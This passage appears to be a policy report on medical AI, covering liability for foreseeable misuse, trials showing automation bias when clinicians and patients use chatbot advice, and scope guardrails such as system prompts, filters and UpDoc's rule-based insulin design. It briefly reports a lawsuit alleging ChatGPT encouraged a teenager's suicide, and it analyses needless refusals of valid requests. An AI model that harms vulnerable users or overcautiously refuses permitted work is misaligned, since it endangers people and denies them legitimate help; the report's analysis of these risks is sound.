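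Interviews are not a good way to learn how people use a system because, as the MHRA notes, people have difficulty describing accurately what they do. Observing them at work shows this more accurately, though what they do can be hard to interpret without asking them questions afterwards. Trials of people using chatbots add evidence about how ordinary users phrase their questions.

Adversarial testing is useful for finding wrong answers because testers can produce many dose questions in an afternoon. It provides little evidence of how often doctors will ask such questions, because the testers chose them. It also doesn't reproduce the behaviour of someone who trusts the tool. A tester looking for errors will notice a wrong dose that a tired doctor would copy into a prescription.

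**Logs of similar products** are the best source for the share of doctors who ask, if privacy law and contracts allow the maker to use them. They show what users typed, but usually not whether anyone acted on the answer. They can also mislead about attention. In the crashes NHTSA examined, drivers had met Tesla's criteria for staying engaged, so a record of those checks would have wrongly suggested that they were paying attention. A hospital's log of "reviewed" drafts could likewise suggest careful review where there was none.

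No study seems to have applied all four methods to one medical AI product and compared the results. Until one does, it would be sensible for a maker to combine the methods and put the most effort into estimating the figure it knows least about. For the dose question, this would mean running a supervised pilot large enough to count the requests.

### Foreseeability in court

After an injury, a court may have to decide whether the maker should have foreseen the misuse. Many American courts treat a design as defective if a reasonable alternative would have reduced the foreseeable risks. Foreseeable carelessness by the user often reduces the damages without ending the claim. Misuse that the maker could not reasonably have foreseen can defeat the claim.

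In *Benavides v. Tesla*, a federal jury in Miami considered a 2019 crash in Key Largo, Florida. The driver had Autopilot on and was reaching for a dropped phone when his car went through a junction and hit a parked vehicle. The crash killed Naibel Benavides Leon, aged 22, and seriously injured her boyfriend, Dillon Angulo. The plaintiffs argued that Tesla had designed Autopilot for controlled-access highways but let drivers use it elsewhere, while its chief executive promoted it as better than a human driver. Tesla argued that the driver alone was responsible, because he was speeding with his foot on the accelerator, which overrode Autopilot, and that no car at the time could have prevented the crash.

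In August 2025, the jury assigned 33% of the responsibility to Tesla and 67% to the driver. It ordered Tesla to pay about $243 million, including $200 million in punitive damages. Tesla said it would appeal. The verdict does not bind other courts, but the plaintiffs' case shows how an operational design domain can be used against a manufacturer. Because Tesla had identified the roads for which Autopilot was suitable, it could not easily claim that use on other roads was unforeseen.

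Law360's *Tesla Driver 'Overrode' Autopilot In Fatal Crash, NTSB Says* covers another case of a driver overriding Autopilot with the accelerator. The car crashed into a house in Texas and killed a 76-year-old woman, and federal investigators found that the driver had pressed the accelerator fully. The finding supports Tesla's account of why the car accelerated. However, the more often drivers do this, the harder it becomes for any carmaker to call it unforeseeable.

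OpenAI raised the misuse defence in *Raine v. OpenAI*, filed in California in August 2025. The parents of a 16-year-old who died by suicide allege that ChatGPT encouraged him and that OpenAI released the model without adequate safeguards. In its November 2025 answer, OpenAI denied causing his death and attributed the harm partly to misuse and unforeseeable use. It cited terms that barred minors from using ChatGPT without parental consent and users from bypassing its safeguards, and said that the chatbot had repeatedly directed him to seek help. The family's lawyer replied that the teenager had used ChatGPT as OpenAI had programmed it to work. The terms are evidence of what OpenAI intended, but they don't make it unforeseeable that a teenager would ignore them.

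In the EU, the revised Product Liability Directive (Directive 2024/2853) applies to products placed on the market after 9 December 2026 and expressly covers software. A product is defective if it lacks the safety that the public can rightly expect or that the law requires. Courts must consider the product's reasonably foreseeable use and the effect of any ability to keep learning after release. Under the directive's recitals, foreseeable use includes misuse that is not unreasonable in the circumstances, such as misuse caused by a machine operator's lapse of concentration. Adding a warning does not make a defective product safe.

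The directive would treat a bystander like Benavides Leon differently than the Florida jury did. If a defect and another person's carelessness together cause the damage, the maker is still fully liable to the victim, though it may be able to recover some of the money from the other person. The victim's own carelessness can reduce the compensation. A patient who received a wrong dose could therefore claim the full loss from the maker of a defective tool, even if the doctor should have noticed the error.

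Claimants with a plausible case can also ask a court to order disclosure of relevant evidence, which could include the maker's risk file. The maker would find it difficult to explain an entry showing that it expected four harms a month and accepted them. Leaving the entry out would offer little protection, because the test is whether the use was reasonably foreseeable, even if the maker never wrote it down.

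## How do users and settings change what a system does?

The estimate of four harms a month in the dose example depended partly on how often a doctor would act on a wrong answer, which a maker can't learn by testing the model alone. In experiments, people using a language model often do much worse than the model does by itself, and sometimes worse than people who don't use one.

### The Oxford trial

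In *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public*, Bean, Payne and colleagues gave 1,298 UK adults medical scenarios to judge as though they had fallen ill at home. Three doctors wrote the ten scenarios, including one about a student with a sudden, severe headache. The three agreed on the right level of care for each scenario, on a five-point scale from self-care to an ambulance. Four other doctors listed the conditions that might explain the symptoms.

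The researchers randomly assigned participants to use one of three language models or to join a control group, whose members could use any method they would normally use at home. Most of the control group searched the internet or relied on what they already knew. Each participant judged up to two scenarios, choosing a level of care and naming the conditions they had considered, until each group had produced 600 answers.

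| | GPT-4o | Llama 3 | Command R+ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Participants | 340 | 343 | 314 |
| Model alone names a relevant condition | 94.7% | 99.2% | 90.8% |
| Model mentions one in conversation with a participant | 65.7% | 67.0% | 73.2% |
| Model alone chooses the right level of care | 64.7% | 48.8% | 55.5% |

Participants using the models named a relevant condition in fewer than 34.5% of cases and chose the right level of care in fewer than 44.2%. The 301 people in the control group chose the right level of care about as often, but their odds of naming a relevant condition were 1.76 times those of participants using the models.

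The models named a relevant condition about 95% of the time when they had the full scenario, but only about 69% of the time when a participant described it. Participants' final answers named a relevant condition less often still, by at least another 34 percentage points.

Bean and colleagues read 30 of the transcripts to find out why. In 16 of them, the participant's first message left out necessary information, and only 7 of those 16 participants mentioned more symptoms later. The models suggested an average of 2.21 conditions per conversation, of which about a third were correct. Of the conditions participants then listed, 38.7% were correct, barely better than if they had picked from the suggestions at random.

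Small differences in wording could greatly change a chatbot's advice. Two participants described the symptoms of a brain haemorrhage in very similar messages. GPT-4o told the one who wrote of a "terrible headache" that it might be a migraine and advised resting in a dark room, according to Science News' *Real-world medical questions stump AI chatbots*. It correctly told the other to seek emergency care.

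The usual tests before release would not have revealed these problems. The models sometimes scored over 80% on medical exam questions about the same conditions for which participants using them scored under 20%. When the researchers replaced the participants with language models playing patients, the simulated patients named a relevant condition in 60.7% of cases, but their scores on each scenario were unrelated to those of real people.

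### Newer models

The trial ran from August to October 2024, and its participants were not ill. The Star's *Health advice from AI Chatbots is frequently wrong, study shows* (2026) reported OpenAI's response that it had phased out the model used in the trial and that its current models answer health questions significantly better. Better answers would help with the first breakdown, in which patients leave out information, only if the model also prompted them for it.

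In *LLMs for Medical Consultation Are Evaluated Too Late*, Hua, Ayubcha and colleagues (2026) sent messages from four scripted patients to newer models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, including Gemini 3.5 Flash and Claude Sonnet 4.6. One patient opened with "throwing up feel sick maybe food poisning" and only later mentioned diabetes and a skipped insulin dose. In 9 of the 12 conversations, the model gave self-care advice before the patient had answered any question.

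The researchers then added a short general instruction to ask the most important questions first. None of the 12 conversations then began with self-care advice, and 10 contained a summary that the patient could read to a clinician, which none had before. But even with the instruction, only one of the three models' first replies to the vomiting patient included a question about chronic illness or medication. The study was small, and it had no human participants, which the Oxford results suggest is a serious limitation. Still, it shows that two products built on the same model can behave very differently.

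*A prospective randomized study of patient-centered AI for clinical visit preparation* (2026) describes a larger trial, offered to 5,960 US adults on the Google Health App. It compared a chatbot that had minimal instructions with two versions that took users through set steps to prepare for a doctor's appointment. Clinicians rated the structured conversations as more comprehensive, better suited to the patient and about as safe. Participants who used the structured versions more often said they felt prepared. However, they were surveyed straight after the conversation, and feeling prepared does not show that they made the right decision.

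Evidence about ChatGPT Health is mixed. According to *CARE-Bench* (2026), Ramaswamy and colleagues found that it recommended too little urgency in 51.6% of clear emergencies and too much in 64.8% of cases that patients could manage at home. *Evaluation format, not only model capability, shapes measured triage failure* (2026) attributes part of this failure to the test's exam-like format. Both findings could be right, but neither shows what patients would have done with the advice. Nobody seems to have repeated the Oxford design with the latest models, so we don't know how much of the gap has closed.

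### Clinicians with AI advice

Doctors are better able to judge an answer, but they can still accept wrong advice from a machine (automation bias) or reject correct advice (which researchers often call algorithm aversion).

*Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports a 2025 trial with 44 doctors in Pakistan who had completed 20 hours of AI training, including how to evaluate AI output critically. They diagnosed six written cases and could choose to consult ChatGPT-4o's recommendations. For half of the doctors, the researchers had put deliberate errors into three of the six recommendations. These doctors scored 73.3% for diagnostic reasoning, compared with 84.9% for the others, a difference of 14 points after adjustment. The scores cover all six cases, so if the two groups did equally well on the three with unaltered advice, the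 difference on the other three was about 28 points.

An earlier study by Dratsch and colleagues, reviewed in *Augmentation or erosion?*, found an even larger effect in breast screening. Twenty-seven radiologists rated mammograms with suggestions they believed came from a new AI product. When the suggestion was wrong, inexperienced readers' accuracy fell from about 80% to 20%, and very experienced readers' accuracy fell from 82% to 46%. Because 30% of the suggestions in the main part of the experiment were wrong, the study shows how strongly a wrong suggestion can influence a reader, but not how often this happens in a real clinic.

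Some agreement with wrong advice is coincidence, because a doctor and a model can make the same mistake independently. Cusacovich, Pinilla and Garcia Castro (2026), in *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations*, accounted for this by comparing consultations with and without a visible AI assistant. Thirteen family doctors in Spain held 260 spoken consultations with simulated patients. When the assistant's leading suggestion was wrong, doctors who could see it made the same diagnosis in 55.8% of cases, compared with 38.8% for doctors who couldn't. The difference was not statistically significant.

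The assistant also helped doctors, who had the correct diagnosis among their top three in 74.6% of consultations with it and 62.3% without it. The comparison favored the assistant because the unassisted doctors could not look anything up. One author is also affiliated with the assistant's maker.

Ignoring good advice can be just as harmful. *Perspectives on the Limits and Clinical Alignment of Medical AI* discusses a 2024 trial in which 50 doctors scored a median of 76% with a language model and 74% without one. The model alone scored 16 percentage points higher than the unassisted doctors. *Safety of a large language model-based clinical decision support system* reports that clinicians at Penda Health in Kenya ignored many beneficial recommendations from a decision support tool. The clinicians said they lost confidence in the tool after it gave advice that didn't fit the case.

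*Deep Learning–Assisted Diagnosis of Middle Ear Diseases in Otoendoscopy*, a study of ear images, shows clinicians relying on AI both too much and too little. Their first diagnosis differed from the AI's in 499 of 1,300 assessments. They accepted the AI's diagnosis in 79% of these cases and were then right 96% of the time. When they rejected it, they were right in only 32% of cases. Professors rejected it more often than junior doctors did, but most of their rejections also ended in a wrong diagnosis. *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), a study of pathologists' work, also links experience to less reliance on AI and warns that experienced users may underuse accurate advice. Makers therefore can't assume that senior users are safer with every product.

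The balance between rejecting correct advice and following incorrect advice also varies by task. In *What is Human in Judgment?* (2026), which compared US military academy cadets with the general public, about 45% of each group rejected an algorithm's correct advice, while fewer than 10% followed its incorrect advice.

### The same output in different settings

Suppose the note-taking tool displays "Likely cause of cough: acid reflux". A respiratory doctor who has just examined the patient will probably treat this as one possibility to check, but a patient reading it at home may cancel their appointment.

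Even partial medical training seems to help people use such an answer. In *Large language models enhance diagnostic reasoning of medical students in rheumatology*, students with a language model got the leading diagnosis right 77.5% of the time, compared with 32.4% for students without one. The Oxford participants had no comparable improvement. The studies used different tasks and models, so comparing them doesn't measure the effect of training, but the difference is a good reason not to infer results for patients from a trial with clinicians.

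In an emergency department, even a trained reader may have no time to check a system's output. *Integrating Large Language Models Into Trauma Education for Medical Students* reports a small randomised trial in which student teams handled simulated injuries. The teams with a language model were no faster or more accurate than those without one, and in 3 of the 18 scenarios, every team with the model chose a wrong answer. These teams often paused to read the output and talked to each other less, which would matter more around a trauma patient than in a cough clinic.

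The doctor expects to correct the line if it appears in a draft. If the tool instead saves it directly to the patient's record, another doctor may read it six months later as a colleague's finding, with no recording of the consultation to compare it with.

The difference between a draft and a direct entry can be small in practice. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes an experiment in which 2,784 people checked AI suggestions on an annotation task and were less likely to correct wrong ones when doing so took extra effort. If changing a diagnosis in a draft takes four clicks, an error may therefore reach the record even though the doctor technically reviewed it.

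### When information becomes advice

The purpose of a conversation can change partway through. In one of Hua and colleagues' scripts, a patient writes "leg sore maybe pulled it". She later mentions swelling in one calf after a long journey, hormonal contraception, and a plan to massage the leg and go to work. Although she never asked for triage, the conversation is now about whether she can safely delay treatment for a possible blood clot.

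In the runs without the added instruction, all three models began with advice for a muscle strain. Across the scripts, they corrected a dangerous plan in 8 of 9 cases once the patient had stated it. The greater danger is that the patient stops reading after the first reply. A provider that tests each answer separately would probably pass that reply, because its advice is reasonable for a muscle strain.

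Long conversations are also difficult for the models themselves. On *MedMT-Bench* (2026), which tests whether models remember and understand long medical conversations, GPT-5 answered correctly about 60% of the time and the older GPT-4o about a third of the time.

A patient can act on a system's information as if it were advice, without sending another message. In *A Man Asked ChatGPT How to Cut Salt From His Diet*, Illingworth retells the case of a man who read in ChatGPT that bromide can replace chloride, a statement that might have been harmless in a chemistry lesson. He ate sodium bromide instead of salt for three months and spent three weeks in hospital with poisoning.

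A chatbot's advice to patients can also influence doctors who never see the conversation. In *Directional AI Advice*, Chen, Li and colleagues (2026) randomly offered patients at a Chinese hospital a chatbot before their appointments, in an experiment covering more than 10,000 visits. The chatbot attached cautions to 87.6% of its mentions of antibiotics, but recommended diagnostic tests without reservation 94.5% of the time. Only 17% of patients offered the chatbot used it. Even so, the share of visits ending in a prescription fell by 4.6 percentage points from 87%, and the share with a diagnostic test rose by 2.7 points from 23%.

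These effects occurred mainly among doctors who said they were open to patients' input. The researchers found no sign of worse health in the short term, and some of the missing prescriptions may have been unnecessary. But if the chatbot's maker described it only as a source of information, the description would omit its effect on treatment.

### Does review weaken as systems improve?

Human review could make a system safer, even though it does little to change the system's legal classification, as described earlier. But participants in the MHRA workshop worried that doctors would check a tool's output less carefully as the tool became more accurate.

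Invented figures show how much this could matter. Suppose 100 of every 1,000 drafts contain a serious error and doctors catch 80% of them, so they miss 20. The maker then improves the model until only 20 drafts in 1,000 contain a serious error. If doctors then trust it more and catch only 20% of the errors, they still miss 16. The model makes 80% fewer serious errors, but patients are only slightly safer because the number doctors miss falls by just 20%.

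The evidence that reliability causes this decline is incomplete. In the mammography study, the first ten suggestions were correct, to build the readers' trust before the wrong ones appeared. That fits the theory, but a proper test would need a second group that saw errors from the start. In two experiments by Vinas, Blanco and Matute (2026), reported in *Doctors vs. Algorithms*, an AI system wrongly sorted fictitious patients by their sensitivity to a treatment. Doctors struggled to learn that the classification was wrong, even though feedback on each patient contradicted it. Experience with a system may therefore not be enough to correct misplaced trust.

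Other evidence suggests that clinicians don't always defer to AI tools. *An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions* reports a trial in real clinics of a chatbot that prepared patients for a specialist appointment. The researchers found no systematic difference between doctors' notes written with and without the chatbot's help, which suggests that doctors weren't simply copying its assessments. This finding doesn't show whether they would have noticed an error. The Kenyan clinicians trusted their tool less as they used it, because they had seen it fail.

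These results are compatible if people adjust their trust to the errors they notice. Users will lose confidence in a tool that makes frequent, obvious mistakes and gain confidence in one whose mistakes are rare and plausible. Makers are most likely to rely on review for the second kind of tool. Researchers could test this convincingly by following the same doctors for months and inserting known errors at intervals, with safeguards to stop those errors reaching patients.

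### Which review designs hold up

The strongest direct evidence supports giving reviewers a second source of information about each case. *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges* reports a trial in which 72 doctors with AI training worked through six cases with recommendations from ChatGPT-5.1, three of which contained deliberate errors. Half of the doctors also saw the model's score on a benchmark and a traffic-light rating of each recommendation, calculated from the assessments of three other language models. These doctors scored 7.6 points higher than the other half (95% confidence interval 1.4 to 13.9).

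The method may work less well in practice. The researchers planted these errors in ChatGPT's advice, so there was no particular reason for the other models to make the same ones. If an error arose naturally, all four models might make it, and the light would be green.

Asking the doctor to decide before seeing the AI's answer is promising but less well tested. *Understanding the influence of design-related factors on human–AI teaming*, a study of face matching, cites preliminary evidence that this reduces reliance on wrong advice. A meta-analysis of 52 healthcare studies, summarised in *Large Language Models in Clinical Trial Recruitment*, found that teams did better when clinicians considered the AI's output alongside their own assessment than when the clinician or the AI handed work over to the other. Both findings suggest that it is better for reviewers to form their own opinion than only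 to approve a finished result.

Explanations help only if the reviewer can check them. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*, a review, reports that explanations don't consistently reduce automation bias and can increase trust in wrong recommendations, and that people defer more to a system as its output becomes harder to verify. *Eye-Tracking Evidence That Verifiable Explanations Support Visual Evidence Checking*, a study of chest X-rays, found that verifiable explanations helped readers check the image itself. In *Agentic AI Enhances Physician Trust in Clinical Decision Making* (2026), a version of OpenAI's o3 that showed its tool use reduced the number of correct outputs doctors distrusted from 37 to 5. The number of wrong outputs they trusted fell much less, from 67 to 49.

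Warnings are easy to add, and their wording can affect how often users accept an AI's errors. *Warning people about the risk of AI error* reports an experiment with 175 students who classified fictitious tissue samples. Students who had read that the AI was wrong 20% of the time accepted fewer of its errors than those who had read that it was right 80% of the time, though the two statements contain the same information. It is unclear whether the effect would last through a year of clinical work.

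### What the statement should say about people and workflow

The repaired statement for the note-taking tool requires doctors to write down a provisional diagnosis before opening the list of causes. The evidence partly supports that rule, but it supports less strongly the requirement that they complete "the maker's training". The doctors in Pakistan had 20 hours of training and still followed wrong advice. The statement should specify what users must be able to do after training, such as finding errors in sample drafts, and the maker should test whether they can.

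It should also describe the review in enough detail for a hospital to recognise when its own workflow differs. For this tool, the maker might add:

The doctor who conducted the consultation reviews the draft before seeing the next patient. The software shows the patient's supporting words next to each suggested cause. The doctor can correct any entry in one step, and nothing enters the patient's record until the doctor signs.

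Each sentence describes a condition that the maker can reproduce in a trial. If a hospital sends the drafts to a different doctor at the end of the day, the maker's results may no longer apply. A later section covers how far the hospital should then do its own assessment.

A tool for patients needs a different intended-use statement, because no reviewer checks the output before the patient makes a decision. The maker should say what the tool asks before it gives advice and which decisions patients are likely to make with the answer. "Provides health information" is too vague. In a 2026 US poll cited in *CARE-Bench*, 32% of adults had used a chatbot for health information in the past year. Of those users, 41% said a major reason was to look something up before deciding whether to see a health care provider. A maker whose customers use its product this way should either include that decision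 in the intended use and test the product with members of the public, or treat this use as a foreseeable misuse and design against it.

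## Can a system be kept within its stated use?

Leaving a use out of the intended-use statement is not enough to prevent it. Even if the statement excludes dosing, the note-taking tool might still answer a doctor's question about a child's dose. A scope guardrail is a technical limit meant to stop a system from answering or acting outside its intended use.

Providers have roughly five ways to keep users and systems within the stated use. From weakest to strongest, they are warnings, instructions to the model, filters, restricted menus of tasks, and designs in which a fixed program makes the decision and the language model only converses. This order is based on how each one works, not on trials comparing them. A product can combine several.

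### Warnings and instructions

Adding a warning to a system doesn't limit what it can do, and people already use general-purpose models for health decisions despite the warnings. A warning also doesn't change the content of an answer. If the tool displays a child's dose followed by "check with a pharmacist", the doctor still sees the dose. The FDA seems to take a similar view. According to *FDA Releases Generative AI Medical Device Discussion Paper* (2026) by Innolitics, a consultancy for makers of medical software, the agency would use the substance of an answer to judge how directive it is, and adding "talk to your doctor" would not make it less directive.

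The provider can also give the model standing instructions, often called a system prompt, that are sent with every request. For the note-taking tool, they might include "Only edit the note. Do not answer questions about doses." The model generates its answer from the instructions and the user's request together. The instructions make an out-of-scope answer less likely, but there is no separate check to block one if the model produces it.

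*Unregulated large language models produce medical device-like output* (Weissman, Mankowitz and Kanter, 2025) tested whether instructions could keep two general models, GPT-4 and Llama-3, from giving the kind of advice that would make them medical devices. In instructions based on FDA guidance, the researchers told each model that it was a support tool in an outpatient clinic, that it could give a health professional supporting information, and that it must not give specific directives on diagnosis or treatment, especially in an emergency.

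Each model then received a question about preventive care, followed by one about an emergency: cardiac arrest, sepsis, anaphylaxis, stroke or opioid overdose. Because a language model can answer the same question differently each time, the researchers ran each of the five scenarios five times, for a total of 25 emergency answers per model.

All the final answers about preventive care followed the instructions. In response to plain requests about the emergencies, GPT-4 gave device-like advice in all 25 answers and Llama-3 in 13 of 25 (52%). Weissman and colleagues also tried a longer prompt with 48 examples of device and non-device advice copied from the FDA's guidance, but the overall rates were the same.

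I would not apply these percentages to a current product. The models date from 2024, and newer ones may follow instructions better. A short instruction did change newer models' replies in the study by Hua and colleagues, but it asked them to do something extra, which is probably easier than withholding help. These percentages also seem to come from rules typed into ordinary chat sessions, whereas a provider can set rules at a level that the model is trained to prioritize. With only five emergencies tested, the percentages may also depend heavily on the choice of emergencies.

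Emergencies are also where it is least clear that the system should obey the instruction. Some of the device-like answers told the user to call emergency services or start resuscitation, and someone could die if a tool withheld this advice to stay within its scope. Weissman and colleagues judged all the suggestions clinically appropriate, which is hard to reconcile with their list of examples, in which Llama-3 recommends aspirin for an opioid overdose. Still, a provider writing a refusal has to decide what the system should say instead of answering, and "I can't help with that" is a bad choice in an emergency.

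Interviewed for Penn LDI's *How AI's Growing Role in Nursing Raises Questions About Safety*, Weissman said that it is "very hard to get LLMs to stay focused" on one approved use. He suggested better ways of constraining their output, similar to the mechanisms developers already use against copyright infringement and dangerous information.

### Filters and menus

A filter is a separate check on what goes into the model or what comes out of it. An input filter can block a question about dosage before it reaches the model, and an output filter can block an answer containing a dose before the doctor sees it. This is stronger than an instruction because the answer has to get past a second system. Innolitics recommends limiting both inputs and outputs so that a user can't use a cleared device as a general-purpose chatbot like ChatGPT.

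In the Weissman study, Llama-3 began to give device-like advice in 4 of the answers about preventive care and then replaced it with an apology, possibly because of something like an output filter. A doctor might well have read the advice before it disappeared, so an output filter should finish its check before anything appears on the screen.

Filters block some permitted uses and allow some prohibited ones. The note-taking tool is supposed to record chest pain if the patient mentions it, but not to suggest a cause. A filter that looks for the words "chest pain" would block good notes. One that checks the task as well as the topic would do better, but it may also need the earlier messages, because "And for her brother?" could be a question about a dose or about a family history of asthma.

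A restricted menu avoids much of this because users can't type open-ended requests. The maker of the note-taking tool could replace the text box with buttons marked "shorten", "correct spelling" and "add codes". A doctor who wants a child's dose then has nowhere to ask for one. But users also can't make useful requests that the maker didn't think of, such as putting the medication changes at the top.

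A menu restricts what users can request more than what the model produces. A model that receives only the command "shorten" could still drop a symptom or add a diagnosis that nobody mentioned, so the maker would need to check the output.

### UpDoc: a fixed program with a conversation around it

In the strongest design, a conventional program makes the decision instead of the language model. The model turns what the patient says into entries such as a glucose reading, the program applies fixed rules to those entries, and the model may then explain the result. The program always reaches the same decision from the same entries.

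UpDoc, an insulin app from a company of the same name, seems to work this way. The FDA cleared it on 23 December 2025, under the number K253281, as substantially equivalent to an older dose calculator called d-Nav. According to the FDA's *510(k) Substantial Equivalence Determination Decision Summary*, UpDoc provides medication management for patients aged 18 or over with type 2 diabetes. It is available only on prescription and is not for type 1 diabetes. It works in four steps:

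1. A clinician sets a plan for the patient in a web portal, including the type of insulin, the starting and maximum doses, the glucose targets and the rule for adjusting the dose.
2. The patient reports glucose readings, meals, symptoms and doses taken, by voice, text or manual entry. Glucose readings can also come from a connected meter.
3. A cloud-based program computes the insulin instructions from these reports and the clinician's settings.
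4. The app passes the instructions to the patient.

The company's summary, which the FDA (2025) published with its clearance letter, describes further limits. By default, the program can change a dose by no more than 20% at a time, so a patient on 30 units could move to between 24 and 36, though the clinician can set a different limit. If the patient reports a symptom that the plan covers, the program may adjust the dose, or lock and tell the patient to seek medical attention. If the plan doesn't cover the symptom, the program always locks and gives that advice.

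The main advantage of this design is its rule for unlisted symptoms. UpDoc only has to detect that something is not on the list, whereas the provider of an open-ended chatbot has to foresee the dangerous questions and block them.

The FDA's summary mentions a "Conversation Service", also called the UpDoc Agent, but no language model. The language-model claim comes from UpDoc (2026), which announced in June that it had clearance for the first software medical device to use "patient-facing large language models". Innolitics could not tell at the time whether the announcement referred to the December clearance or a newer one (*First FDA-Cleared AI Agent and LLM Enabled Device Confirmed*, 2026). The law firm Steptoe treats the announced clearance as the December one.

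After the August discussion paper, however, a US health department spokesperson told MedTech Dive that the FDA had not yet authorised any device enabled by generative AI. This is a guess, but both statements could be true if the agency doesn't count a device whose model only handles the conversation.

### What the UpDoc evidence covers

The FDA's decision summary lists "Not applicable" under both "Non-Clinical Performance" and "Clinical Studies". The company did no clinical testing for the submission, according to its own summary. The FDA relied on software documentation and testing, cybersecurity work, and usability studies with patients and clinicians. It concluded that users could complete all critical tasks safely, but its summary doesn't include the number of participants or the number of errors they made.

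This seems defensible for the dose calculation, because the clinician sets the rules, engineers can test the program exhaustively against them, and a similar calculator was already on the market. It is less reassuring about the conversation, since Innolitics argues that the biggest risk from the language model in such a design is now that it fails to "extract and route the right facts", rather than that it invents a dose.

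Suppose a patient says her glucose was 110 and the conversation service records 210. If this happens several days running, the program may correctly apply its rule to the wrong numbers and raise a dose that should have stayed the same. The 20% limit reduces the harm from a single step but doesn't correct the cause. A missed symptom could be worse, because the lock depends on the program receiving it. A hospital would want to know how often the service records a wrong reading and how often it misses a symptom, but the FDA's summary gives neither figure.

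An earlier trial offers some support for the general approach. *Use of Voice-Based Conversational Artificial Intelligence for Basal Insulin Prescription Management* (Nayak, Vakili and colleagues, 2023) randomly assigned 32 adults with type 2 diabetes to a voice assistant or to standard care. Patients using the assistant reached their best insulin dose in a median of 15 days, compared with more than 56 days under standard care, and their adherence was 83% compared with 50%. Vakili is now UpDoc's chief executive. The trial was small and finished in 2022, before the company publicly described its product as using large language models, and the FDA's summary doesn't cite it. The trial is better evidence for adjusting insulin between appointments under a clinician's plan than for the current conversation service.

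The fixed program also controls only the decision. If a patient asks the agent whether a new painkiller is safe with insulin, the dosing rules do not affect the reply. A maker that uses this design still needs instructions or filters for the rest of the conversation, and has to test them.

Steptoe expects later companies to let the model make a little more of the decision with each new product. UpDoc is already working on a broader system. In September, UpDoc (2026) announced that ARPA-H, a US government agency that funds health research, had selected it to lead development of an autonomous clinical AI system. Separating the conversation from the decision will be harder in that system, unless clinicians can write the decisions as rules beforehand, as they do for insulin.

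### What a scope test measures

A provider can check a guardrail by sending the finished product requests both inside and outside its intended use and counting how many of each it answers. The FDA's discussion paper, *Considerations for the Regulation of Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices*, includes such a test among ten proposed elements of benchmarking and calls it "scope maintenance and boundary adherence". The agency stresses on the paper's web page that the paper is for discussion only and is neither draft nor final guidance.

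As Innolitics describes it, the element covers both deliberate attempts to push a system past its limits and ordinary conversations that gradually drift out of scope. Refusing too much also counts as a failure, because otherwise a product could pass by refusing everything. The test would apply to the device as users will receive it, with its instructions and filters in place, not to the underlying model alone.

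Suppose the maker of the note-taking tool collects 1,000 requests, 100 of them outside the intended use. The tool answers 10 of these 100 and refuses 45 of the 900 valid ones. Of its 865 answers, 10 (about 1.2%) are out of scope. In another hospital, 300 of every 1,000 requests are out of scope. The same tool has the same error rates there, but about 4.3% of its answers are out of scope.

| | First hospital | Second hospital |
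|---|---|---|
| Out-of-scope requests | 100 | 300 |
| Answered anyway (10%) | 10 | 30 |
| Valid requests | 900 | 700 |
| Refused needlessly (5%) | 45 | 35 |
| All answers | 865 | 695 |
| Share of answers out of scope | 1.2% | 4.3% |
| Share of refusals that were needless | 33% | 11% |

A maker that advertised "98.8% of answers within scope" would mislead the second hospital, even though the figure is true for the first. The 10% and 5% rates are more useful because a hospital can combine them with its own mix of requests. But these rates will also change if the second hospital's out-of-scope questions are of a different kind, since a tool that reliably refuses to discuss chest pain may still answer questions about doses.

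Suppose the maker tightens the filter, and the tool then answers only 2 of the 100 out-of-scope requests in the first hospital but refuses 180 of the 900 valid ones. This change prevents 8 out-of-scope answers but adds 135 needless refusals, or about 17 for each answer prevented. That may be justified if the 8 answers would have been children's doses, but not if they would have been referral letters, which the statement omits but which carry less risk. Test results should therefore be reported by type of request, with a stricter threshold for the dangerous ones.

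The precision of the estimate also depends on the number of test requests. If the tool answers 10 of 100 out-of-scope requests, the true rate at which it answers them could plausibly be from 5% to 18%. If it refuses all 300 of 300, the true rate could still be as high as about 1%, as with the 300-consultation pilot in the earlier dose example. These figures hold only if the test requests resemble real ones.

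Someone also has to decide which requests are in scope. The repaired statement covers coughs lasting more than eight weeks in patients aged 18 or over. Two graders might disagree about whether a question about a cough of "about two months" is in scope. If graders often disagree about such cases, the maker should probably rewrite the statement before adjusting the filter.

Long conversations need a separate test because they can drift from information into advice, as in the earlier example of the sore leg. According to Innolitics, the FDA would assess realistic conversations as a whole, and would count sending everyone to the emergency department as a harm.

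That last point could be a problem for a design like UpDoc's. A patient who mentions a sore knee may be reporting a symptom that isn't in the plan, and if so, the program locks and advises seeking medical attention. This is a cautious way to handle insulin, but it could cause many needless alarms, and patients who learn that mentioning such a symptom locks the app may stop mentioning symptoms. How serious this is depends on how often patients get locked out, which the FDA's summary doesn't report either.

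### Do strict limits drive users to unrestricted chatbots?

One objection to strict limits is that when a device refuses a question, the user can ask a general chatbot instead. The chatbot has no medical authorisation, and neither the device's maker nor the hospital sees the exchange. On this view, a narrow device's records make it look safe because users have taken their risky questions elsewhere.

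Clinicians can go beyond a system's stated use. In *Artificial intelligence and clinical reasoning*, an interview study with trainee general practitioners in Germany, participants described using language models to look for diagnoses they hadn't considered, and explained how they chose between general and specialised models. Loading Dose AI's *The demo works. That's the easy part* (2026) reports that a California health system discovered in September that an employee had put identifiable emergency department records into ChatGPT to analyse them.

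Neither case shows that a refusal caused the behaviour. The California employee may never have had a restricted tool to use. Mental health is a similar example on a much larger scale. Steptoe points out that more than a million people a week talk to ChatGPT about suicide, while the FDA has not authorised any AI device for mental health. The strict limits of an authorised device therefore can't have driven these users to ChatGPT.

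Even if some users leave, the guardrail may still reduce harm. In the first hospital, the tool correctly refuses 90 out-of-scope requests. Suppose doctors take 40 of those questions to a general chatbot and resolve the other 50 safely by looking up the answer or asking a colleague. AI then answers 50 of the 100 out-of-scope questions, 10 in the tool and 40 in the chatbot, instead of all 100. For these questions, the guardrail increases harm only if the chatbot's answers cause harm more than 2.25 times as often as the tool's would have. That seems unlikely if both run on similar models, since the maker hasn't tested the tool on these questions either. It is more plausible if the tool has access to the patient's record and the chatbot doesn't.

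The objection is much stronger for the 45 valid requests, because the tool has evidence behind those answers and a doctor who is needlessly refused may turn to a product that has none. Doctors who are refused often enough may also stop using the tool, even for the coughs it was tested on.

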